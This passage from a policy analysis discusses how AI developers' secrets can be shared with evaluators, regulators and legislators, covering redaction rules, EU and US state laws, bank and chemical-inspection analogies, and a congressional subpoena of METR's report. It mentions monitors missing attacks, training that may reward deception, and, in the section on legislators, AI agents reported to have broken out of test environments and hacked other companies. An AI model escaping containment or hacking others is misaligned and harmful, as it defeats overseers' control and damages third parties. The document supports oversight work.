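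Embarrassment may be a more practical deterrent to unjustified redactions than a fee. If the public report had to state how many redactions the referee rejected, and on what subjects, a developer would hesitate to request unjustified ones. Any fee for rejected redactions should go to the referee's costs or to a charity, because an evaluator that received it would have a reason to contest every redaction.

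### A sample redaction rule

The rule below is a proposal for an evaluator's report on one developer. Its time limits are suggestions.

| Category | What the developer may remove | What must stay | When the redaction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Algorithms, scoring rules, data mixes | Any safety problem that the method causes | After 12 months |
| Compute and schedule | Exact figures and dates | A range, and whether safety checks came before the risky steps | When the model is released |
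| Attack details | Working attacks and blind spots in monitoring | How serious the weakness is, and whether anyone has fixed it | 30 days after the repair |
| Private details | Names, customer data and legal advice | What happened | Never |

The developer may not redact anything else, even if publishing it would embarrass the company, affect its share price or make it look worse than a rival.

1. The evaluator sends the developer its full draft. The developer has 10 working days to list the passages it wants to remove. For each one it names the category, gives a reason in a sentence and suggests replacement wording. If it misses the deadline, the evaluator can publish the draft as it stands.
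2. The developer can't change the conclusions, the evaluator's level of confidence or its description of what it couldn't see. If a conclusion contains a secret, the two sides rewrite it as a range or a yes-or-no answer.
3. The evaluator has three working days to accept each redaction or contest it with wording of its own.
4. A referee decides the contested passages within five working days by choosing one of the two wordings.
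5. The evaluator publishes on the 20th working day. If the referee is late, the contested passages stay hidden until the decision, but the rest of the report comes out on time.
6. The public report gives the number of redactions in each category, the number the referee rejected, and every conclusion that depends significantly on hidden evidence.
7. The evaluator may say whether the developer's own public statements on the subject give a fair picture of the private evidence.
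8. The developer's board gets the unredacted report on the first day. If the evaluator finds an urgent danger, it doesn't have to wait for any of these steps before warning the board.

Both sides should choose the referee before the work begins, when neither knows which passages they will dispute. A lawyer working with an engineer who has left the industry would suit the job. They should read the disputed passages on the developer's machines and receive the same fee whatever they decide. They also need to pass the same conflict-of-interest checks as the evaluators, since they will see the most valuable lines in the report.

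The referee has to choose one of the two proposed wordings, because a referee who can pick a compromise rewards extreme demands. Suppose a test found that the monitors missed 12 of 40 attacks. The developer wants to write "some attacks", and the evaluator proposes "about 30% of attacks". The referee would probably choose the evaluator's version, since a percentage doesn't help anybody carry out an attack. A developer that expected this would do better to offer "between a quarter and a half" from the start.

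Under this rule METR could have published more of its assessment of Anthropic. The details of individual training methods would have stayed hidden for a year. An estimate of overall progress in algorithms isn't a method, so METR could probably have given at least a range. It could have said whether it had checked for a shortage of chips, staff or ideas, but not which shortage was holding up which part of training. Item 7 would have guaranteed its right to report the 1.97, which it was able to report only because Anthropic chose not to block it.

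Developers will try to stretch the categories, and "training methods" is the easiest one to stretch. Almost any result depends on some method, so a developer could claim that a test score reveals how it trained the model. The referee should ask what a competent rival could do with the passage that it couldn't do without it. If the developer can show only that the passage would impress a rival, the passage should stay.

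The rule also covers only evidence that the evaluator has received. A developer that loses several disputes over redactions may show the evaluator less next time. The evaluator should therefore publish the number of requests the developer refused alongside the number of redactions, so that readers can see whether refusals rise as redactions fall.

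## When the overseer is a government: legal powers and legal secrecy

A private evaluator works at a developer's invitation, and the developer can usually end the arrangement. A regulator acting under a statute can fine a developer that refuses to cooperate. In return, the law usually makes it an offence for officials to pass on what they read, whereas an evaluator who discloses confidential information risks little more than a lawsuit and lost work.

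Compulsion also removes a restraint. In the earlier model, a developer shows its plan only if the benefit b exceeds the expected loss from a leak, p × L. If the law adds a fine F for refusing, the developer complies whenever

b + F > p × L.

Under EU law the fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion. The expected loss from showing the plan to 50 reviewers was $47.6 million, so the company would admit all 50, even though on the same figures the public would be better off with six. Once developers can't refuse, the law has to limit how much information officials request and how many of them read it.

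### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI products using the powers in the European Commission's *Article 74*. The Commission supervises general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, so a developer's most sensitive documents need to go to only one authority.

The Commission normally starts with documents. Article 91 lets it demand any information it needs to check compliance, including the technical file that every developer has to keep on a model, which covers the training method, data and compute. If the documents aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and ask for the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer for refusing access or giving misleading answers.

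The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. They must be independent of every AI provider, which is stricter than the rules most private evaluators follow. Those who sit on the Act's scientific panel must also publish their interests. The independence requirement protects secrets well, but it will exclude some of the few people who could judge a scoring rule for reinforcement learning.

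The duty of secrecy, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, covers the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it against hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The duty has an exception for disclosures that EU trade-secret law permits, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

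A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because the Act sets regulators a high bar by leaving "strictly necessary" undefined, while a company can often obstruct access just by asserting confidentiality. The first complaint seems stronger, because a developer could challenge in court whether the Commission needed a file. But the Article mainly governs what officials do with secrets, and a developer that withheld a file would risk the fine.

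The nearest thing to a compulsory capability plan is a short notice that a developer must send the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers allocate compute well in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. However, the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so lawyers can dispute how far the Commission may investigate a model that a company uses only internally.

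### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It relies mostly on publication. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and, before releasing a frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where developers disclose directly to regulators.

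Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could check an old redaction after an accident.

The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", according to a California Legislature analysis. The office has to provide a confidential channel for the summaries. According to the Legislature's digest, the bill also exempts them from public-records requests, which a rival could otherwise have filed.

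These rules protect secrets partly by not requiring developers to disclose them. The developer writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect the assessment behind it. The duty also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer wouldn't have to report on the internal use of a highly capable model trained with less computation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The department already supervises banks, so it has experience handling company secrets and punishing people who misuse them.

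| | What officials can obtain | What protects it | Maximum fine on a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Documents, the model and its source code | Article 78 and officials' duty of professional secrecy | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Exemption from public-records requests | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Incident reports and safety frameworks | Rules similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
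| US federal framework | Whatever a developer volunteers | General laws on trade secrets and public records | None |

### Voluntary promises and compulsory demands in Washington

President Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary system for government access to powerful models before release. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to work with industry to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). In August the White House said it wouldn't publish the framework for vetting models, and only the companies invited to take part would know the details (Forlini, 2026). Unlike secrecy about a company's model, which protects the company, secrecy about the vetting procedure mainly prevents outsiders from judging whether it works.

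General laws protect what developers hand over. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. An exemption in the Freedom of Information Act also lets agencies refuse public requests for confidential commercial information.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a separate set of promises that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The original text had no dates. The companies agreed on some in December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

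| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The pledges set no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31 and showing the auditor nothing until summer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

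The FTC can already compel companies to hand over evidence. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). It is investigating whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, and it requested marketing material and records of security incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

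Consumer law is not well suited to reviewing a plan, since nobody has yet bought the model it describes. But if a company advertises its caution, its private forecasts may show whether the advertising is honest. Stanciuc also reports that the FTC will send demands to third-party AI organisations. If these include evaluators, the FTC could obtain secrets that a developer shared with them under an NDA. An NDA doesn't override a subpoena, so an access agreement should require the evaluator to warn the developer and give it time to object.

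The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the Accord's deadlines. A company that speaks frankly to the task force is therefore speaking to the head of an agency that may sue it. Aviation regulators faced a similar difficulty, but pilots in the United States have a protection that AI developers lack. They can report their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally can't use those reports to punish them, except for crimes and accidents.

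### What bank examiners have that METR lacks

Anthropic compared METR's embedded team to resident bank examiners when it announced its terms for the team. At the largest American banks, federal examiners work on the premises all year. They can look into any of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They give the bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5 and a list of problems to fix. If the bank doesn't fix them, the examiners' agency can fine it or remove its managers.

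| | Resident bank examiner | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Statute | An agreement that Anthropic can end |
| Company's legal advice | Can read it | Anthropic withholds it |
| Power to force changes | Orders, fines and removal of managers | None |
| Punishment for leaking | Prosecution and a ban from banking | Mainly the agreement and trade-secret law |
| Publication | Almost nothing | Its risk analysis, with narrow redactions |

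Anthropic has a reasonable motive for withholding legal advice, because a company that shows advice to an outsider may lose the right to keep it from opponents in court. Congress solved this for banks with a law that lets them show advice to a regulator without waiving that right. A similar law for AI evaluators would have little downside and would remove one of the standard exclusions.

Everything that bank examiners produce, including ratings and examination reports, is confidential supervisory information. It belongs to the regulator, and even the bank can't publish its own rating. Banks can therefore be candid without panicking their customers, but the public learns very little. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve disclosed that its examiners had 31 unresolved findings against the bank. Depositors hadn't known about them, and the examiners, who had far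 more power than METR, hadn't got the bank to fix the problems in time.

An agency's leaders can also weaken its examiners without changing the law. In August 2026, two bank regulators told examiners to focus on material financial risks and give less attention to process and paperwork, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to drop the new limits because they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI. A similar instruction would do more harm in AI, because an overseer often has little except process and paperwork to examine before anything has gone wrong.

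So the comparison overstates METR's powers and understates its openness. Neither model gives a single overseer a secure right to see the evidence together with the power to act on it and the freedom to tell the public.

### How the New York Fed's secrets reached Goldman Sachs

Criminal penalties don't prevent every leak. In 2014 Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director at Goldman Sachs who advised banks, sought confidential documents from Rohit Bansal. According to American Banker, the Federal Reserve alleged that Bansal then worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and was interviewing for a job at Goldman. Confidential documents kept arriving after Goldman hired him.

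The Fed said Goldman used the information in presentations to win business. Protess (2016) reported that Goldman's investigators found leaked documents on Jiampietro's desk, and that the bank fired both men and notified the Fed. Bansal later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation.

Goldman paid far more than the leaker did. It paid New York's regulators $50 million in October 2015, according to Business Standard, and the Federal Reserve Board (2016) fined it another $36.3 million in August 2016. Jiampietro contested the Fed's case for years before accepting a permanent ban from banking in April 2022, about eight years after the leak (Federal Reserve Board, 2022).

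Punishing the recipient makes sense because the recipient profits from the leak and is usually the one with money. But fines of this size might not deter an AI developer. If a leaked training method were worth $500 million to a rival and the expected fine were $86.3 million, the rival would profit even if it were certain to be caught, as long as it could keep using the method. The threat of a career-ending ban may be a stronger deterrent, since it falls on the person deciding whether to open the file. However, no authority can impose such a ban in AI, because nobody needs permission to work in the field.

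The case also shows a gap in the usual cooling-off rule. A senior American bank examiner has to wait a year before joining a bank he or she examined, so that examiners don't go easy on a future employer. The rule doesn't stop an examiner from taking one bank's secrets to another, and AI developers fear that kind of leak most.

### How chemical inspectors work around trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets international inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants because some industrial chemicals can be made into weapons in a few steps. One solvent used in ballpoint-pen ink, for example, can be converted into mustard gas in a single step. Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their recipes, and the treaty addresses this concern through a procedure called managed access.

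The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the plant's government is responsible for letting them in. A plant that handles large amounts of the ink solvent gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which can last up to 96 hours. The inspectors compare the plant with what its government declared and look for banned chemicals and signs of diverted material.

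The treaty describes managed access most fully for challenge inspections, which one country can demand if it suspects another of cheating. No country has ever demanded one. Staff at the inspected plant can put away sensitive papers, log off computers and cover equipment or control panels. They can also limit chemical tests to checking whether a sample contains a listed chemical. The OPCW's analysis software has a mode that hides everything else in the sample, much as an enclave returns only the agreed answer.

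If there are too many sensitive buildings to open, the inspectors may choose a given number of them at random. In exceptional cases only one inspector enters a particular room.

If a company doesn't let inspectors fully see an item, the government must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that the item has nothing to do with a violation. For example, staff might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. An AI agreement could copy this requirement. A developer that withheld a scoring rule, for instance, would have to offer a test on a partly trained model that should reveal whether the rule rewards deception.

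OPCW inspectors write a factual report within 10 days of a routine visit. The inspected country can attach comments but can't rewrite the text. If questions remain, the OPCW's director-general asks the government to explain, and takes the matter to the organisation's executive council if the explanation isn't good enough. Disputes can therefore reach a body outside the inspected country, whereas Transluce can appeal only within OpenAI.

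Countries also decide in advance which inspectors they will accept, and they can't remove anyone from the team once they have notice of a visit. Under the same rule, AI developers could vet evaluators for security but couldn't exclude a critic just before a difficult review.

The director-general can discipline an inspector who leaks and waive the inspector's immunity from prosecution, and a special commission hears disputes between a country and the organisation. But the treaty exempts the OPCW from liability for its staff's leaks. The United States filled this gap for its own companies by letting them sue the US government for losses that inspectors cause. This amounts to the government insurance against leaks considered earlier, which might make compulsory review easier for AI developers to accept.

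Random selection would also transfer well, though it is better at finding a repeated problem than a single bad experiment. Suppose a developer has 60 folders of training experiments and lets inspectors open 15 chosen at random. If six folders contain rewards for deception, the inspectors have an 84% chance of opening at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 25%.

The biggest difference is that chemical inspectors know what to look for. They can test a sample for a listed chemical without learning how the plant makes its product. No such list exists for deceptive training. Managed access would suit the parts of a capability plan that have clear tests, such as compute limits and monitoring coverage, but someone would still have to read the scoring rule to check for deceptive training.

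### Reasons not to trust a government with the plan

Government agencies have poor security records. In 2025 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that intruders had been reading its officials' email for more than a year. The messages included sensitive details of banks' finances. Some large banks reportedly cut back on the information they sent the agency electronically, and even a compulsory system couldn't entirely prevent that.

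The simplest protection is to leave the documents where they are. The EU's power to evaluate a model covers access by suitable technical means, so the Commission could read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises or through an enclave instead of taking copies. A single secure office would also be safer than several agencies each holding a copy. This objection is strong against collecting plans in a government database but much weaker against inspecting them on site.

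Officials who move to industry are harder to control. The Trade Secrets Act applies to a person "being an officer or employee" of the United States, so it may not cover someone who discloses secrets after leaving. Ordinary trade-secret law would still apply, but the developer would have to discover the leak and sue. For two years after leaving, EU officials need clearance to take related jobs, and the Commission can refuse it. Neither rule fully prevents leaks, so regulators should also let very few people read the most valuable lines.

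Political misuse is perhaps the most serious worry in the United States at present. In June 2026 the Trump administration's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Washington Post reported that lawmakers from both parties asked what analysis officials had done first and whether Anthropic's system was really different from other AI tools. *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026), a fiercely critical Techdirt commentary, blamed an old grudge of the president's. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) explains that in October Anthropic was also seeking a rehearing of a case it had lost in a federal appeals court.

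There is no public evidence that officials used a confidential submission against Anthropic. But a company in that position has reason to wonder who will read a submission that admits gaps in its monitoring. The best protection is a law that limits how officials use the information as well as who they share it with. Under such a law, officials could use a capability plan to order a safety measure, but not to decide who wins a defence contract.

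Developers also fear that a foreign government will help its own companies. The last paragraph of *Article 78* allows EU authorities to share confidential information with regulators in other countries if an agreement guarantees adequate secrecy. Foreign companies in China complained for years that officials and outside experts who reviewed their products could pass secrets to local competitors. The trade agreement that the United States and China signed in January 2020 was meant to stop this. It limits requests to what officials need, bars experts who compete with the company from seeing the material, and requires penalties for leaks. Those terms would suit AI too, though a company has to rely on its own government to enforce them.

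### Whether legislators should subpoena the METR report

Lawmakers have so far asked for developers' evidence mostly by letter, which can embarrass a company but can't compel it to answer. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the letter to Anthropic, which Rep. Casar's office published, the members complained that the company hadn't released the relevant logs. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic to publish METR's findings on the incidents in full and called the company's "unwillingness" to supply information "deeply concerning".

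The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on how fast AI is accelerating the company's research. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks Congress should also ask for everything else Anthropic and Dario Amodei know on the subject. A subpoena makes sense because the report may bear on how much time governments have to act, the public can't read the evidence METR relied on most, and Anthropic, which removed that evidence, has a commercial interest in the report's conclusions. Trade secrecy isn't a valid ground for refusing a congressional subpoena.

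Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of the report on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December. She wrote that the withheld material was highly commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". She acknowledged that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

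Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but pointed out that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His point is a good one, because Anthropic's stated reason explains why it won't publish the evidence, and it had already shown the same evidence to METR in confidence.

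Anthropic could reply that committees sometimes publish what they obtain. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents from the founder of a company that was suing Facebook. A California court had sealed the documents, but the committee published about 250 pages of them because it thought the public interest justified doing so. Parliamentary privilege protected its members from legal action. American legislators have similar immunity. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court held that he was immune from prosecution for it. The people who would receive a subpoenaed report therefore face little of the threat of prison that makes officials careful with secrets.

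The risk of a leak also grows with the number of readers. At the earlier illustrative rate of 0.2% per reader, a committee of 40 members with one aide each would have a 15% chance of leaking the report, compared with 1.6% for eight readers. The president may already limit disclosure of the most sensitive covert operations to eight leaders of Congress.

Eight politicians might struggle to interpret measurements of pretraining progress, though. Congress abolished its own technical research office in 1995, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding it. METR's evaluators could explain the report, but they can't independently check their own judgement. So Congress would need at least two or three independent specialists who had passed the same conflict-of-interest checks as an evaluator.

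A subpoena could also discourage future voluntary reviews. Other companies would see Congress demanding the results from Anthropic because it had let METR in, while developers that had commissioned no such report had nothing comparable to hand over. Congress could avoid this by sending every frontier developer the same questions, such as how much AI is speeding up its research and which bottlenecks it expects over the next year. It could then subpoena the records behind the answers of any company that refused or seemed to be hiding something. This would take longer than demanding one existing report, but it would show whether Anthropic is unusual.
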